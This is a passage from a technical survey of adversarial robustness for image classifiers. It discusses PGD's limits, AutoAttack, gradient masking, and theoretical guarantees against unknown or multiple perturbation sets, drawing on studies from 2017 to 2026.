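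Their analysis also suggests that the local maxima lie closer together when the inputs have a smaller scale, which may partly explain why the losses at these maxima are so similar. But the theorem does not show that PGD finds the highest maximum, and it assumes random weights, as in a network before training. The network must also be very wide, with on the order of $d^{5/2}$ hidden units for $d$ input values. For MNIST, that is about 17 million units, ignoring the unknown constant.

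An exact verifier can measure how much PGD misses on an individual trained network. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated the search for a harmful perturbation into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Each variable records whether a ReLU unit is active, and only units that some perturbation could switch need one. In a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 units, an average of 55 per image could switch. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

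With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, PGD fooled this network on 9.03% of the test images. The verifier found harmful perturbations for 9.74% and proved that none existed for the rest. So no first-order attack, including future ones, can beat PGD by more than 0.71 percentage points on these images. This confirms the conjecture for one small network.

The gap can be much larger. On a different network, trained with a certified method and tested at a limit of 0.4, PGD found adversarial examples for 39.22% of images and the verifier for 48.98%, so PGD missed a fifth of the vulnerable images. Some of those images may resist every first-order attack. For a PGD-trained convolutional network with 4,804 units, the verifier ran out of time on some images, so it could only place the robust risk on the test set between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD found adversarial examples for 4.10%.

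### Stronger gradient attacks

For larger networks, researchers can look for a first-order attack that beats PGD. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. In *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, Liu and Tsang (2020) instead scale the gradient and round it to whole numbers. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.09) and the largest scaled value is 200, PGD moves both pixels by one step, whereas their attack moves them by 200 and 20 steps before the projection.

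Liu and Tsang tested a PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge. PGD with 50 restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.49%. Combining their change with another gradient attack and using 100 restarts reduced it to 88.32%. Yet Liu and Tsang describe PGD-trained networks as robust to any first-order attack, as if Mądry and colleagues had proved their conjecture. The 1.17-point improvement is compatible with the conjecture only if it does not count as significant.

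*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provides the broadest comparison. It identifies two reasons why PGD may miss perturbations, one of which is the fixed step size. Its replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of twice the allowed perturbation and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

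The other reason is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose someone multiplies the weights in the linear example by 200. The predictor gives exactly the same answers as before, but the score at (1, 1) is now 200. The gradient of the loss contains the factor $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. FGSM then returns the input unchanged, although the theorem for linear predictors guarantees its success in exact arithmetic. Croce and Hein therefore use a loss that does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor:

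$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Logits are the scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

Across 43 networks, the best standard version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss, so the choice of loss mattered far more than the step size. A guarantee against first-order attacks therefore has to hold for any loss the attacker chooses, because the attacker may not use the one from training.

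Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, one for each of the two losses, and the DLR version targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

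AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows the robust accuracy of four networks, in percent. Two are Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks, and the other two are defences published in 2020, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Xiao and others.

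| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

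The conjecture holds fairly well for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, where the three gradient attacks differ by less than half a percentage point and the best of them lowers the reported accuracy by 2.76 points. It fails badly for Zhang and Xu's network, where two gradient attacks with the same perturbation set leave accuracies of 71.40% and 37.54%. For another network in the comparison, the accuracies were 89.48% and zero. A developer who measures accuracy only against PGD with the cross-entropy loss cannot tell whether the conjecture holds for their network.

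Croce and Hein could compare their AutoAttack result with a proof for one MNIST network. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, and a verifier had proved that no attack could reduce it below 93.32%. All other attacks together could therefore lower it by at most another 0.64 points.

### Masked gradients

On the PGD-trained MNIST network, Square Attack fooled more images than any of the three gradient attacks, although it uses less information. It also did better on seven of the other eight MNIST networks, and on the remaining one it tied with the best gradient attack at 0% accuracy. On Xiao's network, it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack. A likely reason is gradient masking, where a network's gradients fail to guide attacks to adversarial perturbations that exist.

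In an extreme case, a predictor rounds each input value to the nearest tenth before it computes $2x_1-x_2$. The score is then constant on small squares and jumps at their edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM returns (1, 1) unchanged. PGD stays at its random starting point, which has about a 1.2% chance of already being a successful perturbation. With thousands of input values, that chance becomes very small because random changes mostly cancel. But the perturbed input (0.6, 1.4) still has a score of −0.2, so rounding has not protected (1, 1).

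An attacker who can query the score finds the perturbation without gradients. Lowering the first value to 0.6 gives a score of 0.2, and raising the second to 1.4 gives 0.6. Both changes reduce the original score of 1, so the attacker combines them and succeeds. An attacker can also remove the rounding from a private copy of the predictor, compute the gradient there, and submit the resulting perturbation to the real one. This is called a transfer attack, and it also works with a substitute model the attacker has trained, if the substitute is similar enough.

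The rounded predictor would pass the survival test from the previous section if PGD were the training attacker and rarely started at a successful perturbation. The guarantee would be correct, because PGD's attack error is small. It would extend to every attack that only follows gradients, but an attacker with a few queries could succeed on a large share of inputs.

Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on the definition of the family. If a first-order attack is allowed to use the values of the loss as well as its gradients, it could ignore the gradients and search by trial and error. Square Attack then belongs to the family, and PGD is clearly not universal. Mądry and colleagues instead treat attacks without gradients as a separate "zero-order" class, which they expect to be weaker. Under their definition, this does not refute the conjecture, but the guarantee excludes attacks that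 are easy to carry out.

Gradient masking has misled many researchers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by working around the defences' uninformative gradients. Adversarial training held up better, and two years later Croce and Hein still counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated, although the measured accuracies had fallen by a few points.

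### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations still find masked gradients, including in networks whose developers did not intend to mask them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. After ordinary training, some were so confident that limited numerical precision made their gradients exactly zero, as in the linear example with large weights. A modified DLR loss made the attack work again. On another network, APGD's success did not rise steadily with the size of the allowed perturbation. This is a sign of a failing attack, because a larger perturbation set contains all the perturbations in a smaller one.

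*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed when attackers queried it or replaced its gradients with those of a smoother substitute. Other variants, designed to reconstruct more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. Against these variants, PGD with the true gradients was usually the best attack or close to it, although substitute gradients sometimes did better for perturbations of 16/255. So this kind of preprocessing doesn't necessarily make gradients uninformative.

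The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes two further cases. Some defences that use a diffusion model to remove perturbations looked stronger than they were because evaluators had computed their gradients incorrectly. The review also cites work that traces inflated results for TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, to masking that appears with certain training settings, so even networks trained against an attack can have masking. According to the review, no single procedure yet handles masking in all kinds of systems.

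Gradients can also mislead an attack even when they do not vanish. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. On the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, successive PGD steps point in unstable or even opposite directions. Twenty steps in the same direction move an input 20 step lengths from its starting point, but 20 steps at right angles to each other move it only about 4.5. The paper proves a bound on how much the loss can grow along a PGD path, and this bound is smaller when the steps cancel. However, the bound applies only to points on that path, which an attacker who uses queries or a substitute model does not have to follow.

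A common check for masking is to compare PGD with a gradient-free attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) did this for a range of kernel classifiers and two neural networks. It used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from loss values at random nearby points, usually 16 of them. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except Laplace RFC, a type of kernel classifier that the paper concludes has masked gradients. The check is less convincing when it finds no masking, because SPSA can fail too. On the rounded predictor, for example, it fails if it samples only points too close to the input to cross a rounding edge.

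### What a guarantee for the family would be worth

Mądry and colleagues compare their restriction to first-order attacks with cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. The comparison is useful, but an attacker can choose not to follow gradients and can't choose to have unlimited computing time. Someone with a copy of the network can run a random search as easily as PGD, and someone without a copy usually can't compute its gradients and must rely on queries or transfer. A guarantee for gradient attacks alone therefore doesn't cover many realistic attackers.

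A guarantee against first-order attacks is more useful if the gradients are informative, because other attacks then tend to be weaker. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack, nearly nine points higher than under the best gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that their network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% against a direct attack with the same number of steps. But these measurements cover only particular attacks and give no bound for others.

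For linear predictors, access to the gradient of each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is enough for a guarantee, because one step along each gradient covers all attackers. For neural networks, a perfect attack oracle, an exact verifier or a certificate would be enough, but any of these would make a separate guarantee for first-order attacks unnecessary.

An approximate oracle may be possible for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) shows how an approximate solution to a certain optimisation problem would give one. For each input, the oracle would either certify that no harmful perturbation of size $r$ exists or return one of size at most $\gamma r$, for some factor $\gamma$. With $r=0.1$ and $\gamma=2$, it could reject a predictor because of a perturbation of size 0.2, which the attacker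 isn't allowed to use. CycleRobust could still work with this oracle if some predictor in the class is robust to perturbations of size up to 0.2.

Access to PGD alone is enough only with an additional assumption, such as a small $\eta$ or $\tau$ that holds for every network the training could return. The linear predictor with large weights shows why PGD alone is not enough. On a computer, PGD with the cross-entropy loss finds no successful attack on it, but one step along the gradient of the score, which is also a first-order attack, succeeds. Nobody appears to have proved such an assumption for trained networks of practical size, or to have shown what access is necessary, which was the other half of Montasser and colleagues' question.

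## Assumptions on the family of attacks that make a guarantee carry over

A developer usually knows something about future attackers, even without knowing their exact perturbation set. They may know that attackers make small changes to pixel values but not how small, or they may have collected a few thousand altered inputs. Several theorems turn such partial knowledge into a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack the developer trained against.

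### An unknown set from a known collection

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true perturbation set $U^*$ belongs to a collection that the learner knows. This collection can range from a single set, in which case the learner knows $U^*$, to every possible set, which is the setting Montasser and colleagues studied, with no assumption about $U^*$.

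The easiest collections are ordered by inclusion, meaning that for any two sets in the collection, one contains the other at every input. Balls of increasing radius are an example. Lechner and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition. They call $U_1$ smaller than $U_2$ if, for every input $x$, every predictor in the class $H$ that changes its answer somewhere in $U_1(x)$ also changes it somewhere in $U_2(x)$.

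With an ordered collection, the learner looks for the largest set that some predictor in the class withstands on the whole training sample. Suppose the predictors are thresholds, the training examples are input 2 with label −1 and input 10 with label +1, and the attacker moves inputs in whole steps. At radius 3, the attacker can turn 2 into 5 and 10 into 7, but the thresholds 6 and 7 still classify everything correctly. At radius 4, both inputs can become 6, so no predictor can classify both correctly. The learner therefore chooses radius 3 and returns 6 or 7. If it had assumed a radius of 1, it might have returned the threshold 4, which an attacker with radius 3 defeats.

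In the realizable case, $U^*$ is one of the sets that the class can withstand on the sample, and the largest such set contains it. The returned predictor is then robust to $U^*$ on every training example, although the learner never finds out which set $U^*$ is. One robust minimiser can still fail on new inputs, so Lechner and colleagues combine many of them by boosting. They need on the order of

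$$\frac{d\,2^d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples for a class of VC dimension $d$. The 2026 bagging bound should remove the factor $2^d$, because it holds for any robust minimiser, and a procedure that withstands the largest possible set is also a robust minimiser for $U^*$.

If the collection is finite, the search needs few runs of the robust minimiser. For example, if the radius is stored as a 16-bit number, bisection finds the largest radius in about 16 runs.

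### When no predictor is fully robust

The argument fails in the agnostic case, even for an ordered collection with two sets. Lechner and colleagues' example has three points in a row. The left point has label +1 and makes up a quarter of the data, the right point has label −1 and makes up the rest, and the middle point never occurs. The learner knows that the attacker can move the left point to the middle, but not whether it can also move the right one there.

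If the right point is safe, a predictor that labels the middle +1 has zero robust risk. If the right point is not safe, the same predictor has a robust risk of 75%, while labeling the middle −1 achieves the lowest possible risk, 25%. The training data look the same in both cases, so whichever label the learner picks, its robust risk is at least 25 percentage points above the optimum in one of them.

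A perfect attack oracle settles this with one query. The learner submits the predictor with +1 in the middle, together with the right point, and checks whether the oracle returns the middle point. In general, the learner lists every subsample on which zero robust error is possible for some set in the collection. For each one, it computes the largest such set and a predictor that withstands it, then sorts the subsamples by these sets. The oracle certifies a predictor on its whole subsample exactly when $U^*$ is no larger than the set for that subsample. Bisection therefore finds every subsample on which zero robust error is possible for $U^*$, and the learner continues with the largest of these subsamples.

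With $m$ examples, this takes at most about $m^2$ queries, and $m$ depends on the VC dimension but not on the Littlestone dimension. No learner can learn the class of all thresholds on the real line from the oracle alone for every perturbation set, but the class becomes learnable once the collection is ordered. The result limits the number of examples and queries, but the method is impractical because the learner has to go through up to $2^m$ subsamples.

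### Collections without a single order

A developer may be unsure about the norm as well as the radius. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, one possible attack set contains the images in which no value changes by more than 0.03, and another contains the images within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. Neither set contains the other, so there may be two largest sets that the class can withstand, and a predictor that withstands one may fail on the other.

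Suppose half of the inputs are −3 with label −1 and half are 3 with label +1. The attacker can move inputs on one side of zero by less than 4 and inputs on the other side by less than 2, but the learner doesn't know which side can be moved further. A threshold at 1 has zero robust risk if it is the negative side, and a threshold at −1 does if it is the positive side. The attacker can turn −3 into 0 in the first case and 3 into 0 in the second, so however much data the learner has, any label it gives 0 is wrong for half of all inputs in one of the cases.

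A perfect attack oracle also solves this problem if the collection is a union of $k$ ordered families. The learner trains one predictor for each family, and with high probability at least one predictor has a small robust risk for $U^*$. The learner then uses the oracle to attack all $k$ predictors on fresh examples and keeps the one with the fewest failures. With balls in four norms and 1,000 fresh examples, this takes 4,000 queries. Lechner and colleagues use a more general selection method and also cover the agnostic case.

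For richer collections, a learner may fail even with the oracle. Suppose the two sides have unrelated radii $a$ and $b$. If $a+b=6$, attacks can move the two inputs arbitrarily close to each other, and only the threshold at $-3+a$ has zero robust risk, so the learner would have to identify a real number exactly from a finite number of queries.

### Letting the predictor refuse

Lechner and colleagues' other remedy is to let the predictor refuse to answer. They count a refusal as an error if the input is unaltered, but not if an attacker has altered it.

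With $k$ ordered families, the learner again trains one predictor for each and answers only where all of them agree. In the example with −3 and 3, it combines the thresholds −1 and 1 and refuses between them. An attacker can push −3 to 0 and cause a refusal, but cannot cause a wrong answer in either case. In general, at least one of the $k$ predictors is robust to $U^*$ on nearly all inputs, and every answer the combination gives is also that predictor's answer, so wrong answers are rare. Each predictor is also right on nearly all unaltered inputs, so the predictors seldom disagree on these inputs and the learner seldom refuses them. The guarantee requires the realizable case but no oracle. The number of examples grows roughly with $k^2$.

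For some classes, a learner that can refuse to answer has a guarantee against every perturbation set, without using any attack in training. The learner answers only where all predictors in the class that fit the training data agree. For thresholds, it refuses between the largest training input with label −1 and the smallest with label +1. If some threshold has zero robust risk for $U^*$, that threshold fits the data, so every answer the learner gives agrees with it. The learner's only errors are refusals of unaltered inputs, and few unaltered inputs fall in the gap when the sample is large.

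The condition is a finite disagreement coefficient $\theta$. Take all predictors that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of the inputs, and let $s$ be the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. Then $\theta$ is the largest value of $s/r$ over all $r$. For thresholds, $\theta$ is at most 2, because the disputed inputs lie within a share $r$ on either side of the best threshold. Lechner and colleagues prove that on the order of $\theta^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice.

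Many simple classes fail this condition. Suppose each predictor answers +1 on one interval and −1 elsewhere, and all training examples have label −1. Any new number lies in some tiny interval that contains no training example, so the learner refuses almost every new input. Large neural networks that fit the same data probably disagree on many inputs too.

The value of these guarantees depends on how much harm a refusal can do, as with abstentions in randomized smoothing. For a car's camera, a refusal may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

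### Tolerance

Another way to get an easier problem is to lower the standard of comparison. Suppose the attacker's set $U(x)$ is a ball of radius $r$, and let $V(x)$ be the ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around the same input. A tolerant learner only has to compete with predictors on the larger ball:

$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le\inf_{h\in H}R_V(h;D)+\varepsilon.$$

In the earlier example with evenly spread inputs and a radius of 0.05, a tolerance of $\gamma=0.2$ raises the reference radius to 0.06. The best threshold then has a robust risk of 12%, so the learner's robust risk may reach 12% plus $\varepsilon$ instead of 10% plus $\varepsilon$.

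Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a simple learner for the case where some predictor has zero robust risk on $V$:

1. Run the robust minimiser once for the larger set $V$ and call the result $\hat h$.
2. For any input $z$, return the label that $\hat h$ gives to the larger part of the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$.

Suppose this smoothed predictor is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x)$. Then $\hat h$ is wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$, and that ball lies inside $V(x)$. In $p$ dimensions, $\hat h$ is therefore wrong on at least a share

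$$\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^p$$

of $V(x)$. For every $x$, a finite list of points in $V(x)$ is enough to hit all regions of this size, whichever predictor in the class causes them. The attacker then has, in effect, only finitely many options per input, and in that case a single robust minimiser does generalise to new inputs. The list is purely a device of the proof, and the learner never has to construct it.

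In the class with 100 weak inputs, the predictors are wrong only at isolated points. If the perturbation sets are balls, an isolated point has no volume, so the smoothed predictor outputs +1 everywhere, as the majority vote did. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a proper learner, which must choose a predictor from the class, can fail even with tolerance, so leaving the class is sometimes unavoidable.

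In low dimensions, tolerance also makes random search, a very weak attack, sufficient for checking robustness. With two dimensions and $\gamma=0.5$, the share above is 1/18. If the smoothed predictor has a harmful perturbation in $U(x)$, 100 random points from $V(x)$ all miss the errors of $\hat h$ with a probability of only about 0.3%, so random search would be close to a perfect attack oracle. With 3,072 dimensions, the share is far too small for this to work.

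The dimension also enters the number of examples, which up to further logarithmic factors is

$$\frac{d\big(\log d+p\log(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 3,072 values and a tolerance of 10%, the term $p\log(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 7,400. Montasser points out that the August 2026 bound for bagging removes this term. Bagging's benchmark also uses the attacker's own set, without any tolerance, so allowing a tolerance no longer reduces the amount of data needed.

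The tolerant learner still saves computation, because it runs the robust minimiser once, whereas bagging may need thousands of runs. It also returns a lightly smoothed member of the class instead of a vote among many. The saving is less clear in the agnostic case, because Ashtiani and colleagues' learner then works on a grid of points. For images of this size with a 10% tolerance, the minimiser would have to consider more than $10^{3{,}000}$ grid points per image.

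### Certification with few queries

For some classes of predictors, a few points represent the whole perturbation set. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, study an outsider who can query a predictor's labels but cannot look inside it. They call a class certifiable for $U$ if a fixed number of inputs and queries is enough to estimate the robust risk of any predictor in the class, under any distribution, to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

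If an attacker can move an input in the plane by an $\ell_1$ distance of at most 1, the possible perturbations form a diamond around the input. Suppose each predictor divides the plane along a straight line. A straight line cannot cut off part of the diamond without cutting off a corner, so if the input and all four corners get the correct label, every point in the diamond does. Five queries per input are therefore enough to check infinitely many perturbations. To estimate the robust risk to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, 1,060 random inputs and 5,300 queries are enough.

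If the perturbation set is a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough for a deterministic certifier, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc between the queried points. If a tolerance of $\gamma$ is allowed, the certifier can query the corners of a regular polygon that contains the disc of radius 1 and fits into the disc of radius $1+\gamma$. Eight corners are enough for a tolerance of 10%, and 23 for a tolerance of 1%. The resulting estimate lies between the robust risks for the two discs, up to an error of $\varepsilon$.

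Tolerance is not enough for some simple classes. If each predictor labels a single point of the plane +1 and every other point −1, the class has VC dimension 1, but a certifier has practically no chance of finding the point labeled +1.

Ashtiani and colleagues also show that an attack that makes few queries makes robust learning easier. If the attack is perfect for the class, queries only points in $U(x)$, and makes at most a constant number of queries per input, the learner can add the queried points to the training sample, each with the label of the input it came from. Two predictors that agree on this extended sample return the same labels to the attack, so they are robust on the same training inputs. In the diamond example, 100 training inputs become 500 labelled points, and any straight line that classifies all 500 correctly is robust on all 100 diamonds.

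To get a guarantee for new inputs, the proof also assumes that the class is properly compressible, meaning that a small part of any consistently labelled sample is enough to reconstruct a member of the class that fits the whole sample. In the realizable case, robust learning then needs on the order of $t\log^2t$ examples, where $t=d/\varepsilon^2$. The 2026 bounds are smaller and need neither assumption. But the learner here returns a member of the class, so the outsider's test still applies to the result. A majority vote of three straight-line predictors can have a wedge-shaped boundary, and the tip of the wedge can enter a diamond between two corners, where the five-query test would miss it.

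For neural networks of practical size, nobody appears to have found a short list of points that represents a perturbation set in this way. The theorem requires a perfect attack, and an attack can find perturbations of a network in a few queries without being perfect.

### A perturbation set learned from examples

Nobody can write down a formula for every change in weather or lighting, but people can photograph them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs $(x,\tilde x)$ of an original and an altered input. They train a generator $g$, which takes the original and a short list of numbers $c$, called a code, and produces an altered version. The learned perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain length:

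$$S(x)=\{g(c,x):\|c\|_2\le\rho\}.$$

If every pair in the data differed only in brightness, by up to 30 steps, the generator might learn to add $30c$ to all pixels. With $\rho=1$, the set would include a 17-step change even if no pair differed by exactly that amount, but it would not include rotations. The developer can then use ordinary adversarial training, with PGD searching over codes instead of pixels.

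Wong and Kolter require that $S(x)$ contain a point close to $\tilde x$ for each pair, and they prove that their training method achieves this if its loss gets low enough. The method trains a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network assigns each pair a probability distribution over codes and the generator rebuilds the altered input from a code and the original. The core of the proof is an averaging argument. Suppose the average squared error over normally distributed codes is 0.009, and 90% of the codes are no longer than $\rho$. If all of these had a squared error above 0.01, the average would exceed 0.009, so at least one of them has a squared error of at most 0.01. The rest of the proof shows how much to enlarge the radius to account for the difference between the encoder's distribution and the one that defines the ball.

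This theorem concerns pairs on which the loss is low, and says nothing about alterations nobody has collected. For a fixed predictor $h$, a guarantee for the learned set carries over to the attacker's true set $U$ through an elementary bound:

$$R_U(h;D)\le R_S(h;D)+\Pr\big[U(x)\text{ is not contained in }S(x)\big].$$

Held-out pairs give limited information about the last term. If $S(x)$ comes close to the altered input in all of 1,000 fresh pairs, with 95% confidence it misses at most 0.3% of future alterations of the same kind. But an attacker can look for the alterations it misses. The bound therefore requires that $S(x)$ contain every altered input the attacker could choose, for nearly every input.

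The guarantee may also fail to carry over if $S(x)$ contains only a close approximation of the attacked image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wong and Kolter report an average approximation error of 0.005 on test data. If that is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by about 18 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, more than twice the usual limit of 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10. The predictor then has to withstand this difference as well, for example by being robust on a slightly enlarged $S(x)$.

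In this experiment, the generator learned from 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Wong and Kolter then tested classifiers on three kinds they had left out of training. The table gives the accuracies in percent. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD search over codes within a radius of 10.2.

| Training | Unaltered images | The 12 corruptions | The 3 held-out corruptions | Worst code found |
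|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

The learned set clearly helped with new corruptions, but training on random samples from it gave almost all of that gain. Adversarial training mainly helped against the search for the worst code. The three held-out corruptions came from the same broad categories as the others and were not optimised to fool the classifier, so they show that the set extends to some new alterations, which is weaker than covering a new attack. Even the radius of 10.2 leaves out about a quarter of the codes that the encoder assigned to corrupted images.

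Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. They trained classifiers to identify the materials in each photograph. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training on the learned set raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting found, but lowered it from 45.2% to 41.7% under the photographed lighting conditions.

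### The assumptions compared

The guarantees in the first six rows hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

| Assumption | Access needed | Guarantee | How the assumption could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true set belongs to an ordered collection, and some predictor in the class is robust to it | Training examples and a robust minimiser for every set in the collection | Robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$ for the true set | The attacker combines changes, such as rotation and noise, or no predictor is fully robust |
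| The true set belongs to one of $k$ ordered families | The same, plus a perfect attack oracle | Robust risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class | The attacker uses a change outside all $k$ families, or the oracle misses perturbations |
| The true set belongs to one of $k$ ordered families, some predictor is robust to it, and refusing altered inputs does no harm | Training examples and the robust minimisers | Wrong answers, or refusals of unaltered inputs, on at most a share $\varepsilon$ | Attackers profit from forcing refusals |
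| The class has a finite disagreement coefficient, some predictor is robust, and refusing altered inputs does no harm | Training examples and a way to check whether all predictors that fit them agree | The same, for every perturbation set | Predictors that fit the data disagree on most inputs |
| The attacker stays within radius $r$, and some predictor is robust at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ | One run of a robust minimiser for the larger radius, then smoothing | Robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$ at radius $r$ | Inputs with different labels lie too close together, or PGD stands in for the minimiser and misses large regions of error |
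| The predictor belongs to a class for which a few points represent the perturbation set | Random labelled inputs and label queries | An estimate of the robust risk to within $\varepsilon$ | The predictor is a vote or a neural network outside the class |
| The learned set contains everything the attacker can do to nearly every input | Pairs of original and altered inputs | Robust risk of at most that for the learned set, plus the share of inputs it fails to cover | The attacker picks rare alterations, or a kind that nobody collected |

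## Training neural networks to hold up against attacks not used in training

Most of these assumptions are hard to use with a large neural network. Researchers have instead changed the objective of adversarial training, hoping robustness will extend to other attacks, and then measured whether it does. They have proved theorems about some of these methods, but the evidence that the methods work on real images is experimental.

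An unseen attack may search the same perturbation set more effectively, as AutoAttack does after training with PGD, or it may use a different set. Experiments with different sets often include StAdv, which bends the image by shifting pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv, which changes its colours. The usual summary is union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack on a list.

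### Robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training on several perturbation sets at once cannot always work. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, and $d$ weak features, which follow normal distributions with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

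With $p_0=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.04 can change every feature by up to that amount, which can shift the sum by 400 but can't flip the strong feature. If the attacker instead has an $\ell_1$ limit of 2, the sizes of the changes can total at most 2. That is enough to flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum.

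A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 5% against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and 100% against the $\ell_1$ attacker. A classifier that uses only the sum has errors of 97.7% and 2.4%, respectively. Tramèr and Boneh prove that when the attackers' limits are $2\eta$ and 2, the two errors average at least 50% for every classifier, so no classifier does better on average than one that always gives the same answer.

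This is because the two attackers can make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. If the $\ell_1$ attacker flips the strong feature of an input with label +1, that feature is −1 with probability 95%, and the weak features still have mean 0.02. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker raises every weak feature of an input with label −1 by 0.04, the result has the same distribution, so any answer is wrong for one of the two labels.

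Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of perturbation types mutually exclusive. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The conflict depends on the size of the perturbations. If the $\ell_1$ attacker's limit were below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign, and a classifier that uses it would have only 5% error against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are much more complicated than this example.

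The conflict was much milder in their experiments on CIFAR-10. When trained and tested on the same attack, networks reached 71.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 and 66.2% against $\ell_1$ perturbations of about 7.8. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network had a union accuracy of only 16.4%. Training on whichever of the two perturbations caused the higher loss for each image raised this to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that a single network could have reached without any conflict.

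On MNIST, training against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together gave a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of masked gradients. Most pixels in these images are black, and the networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can't raise black pixels above that threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so the attacks used in training missed perturbations that gradient-free attacks later found.

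Tramèr and Boneh also tested mixtures, which can lie outside the union of the sets. They combined a weaker rotation with a weaker $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, for example each at half strength. This lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, although the networks had trained on both types at full strength.

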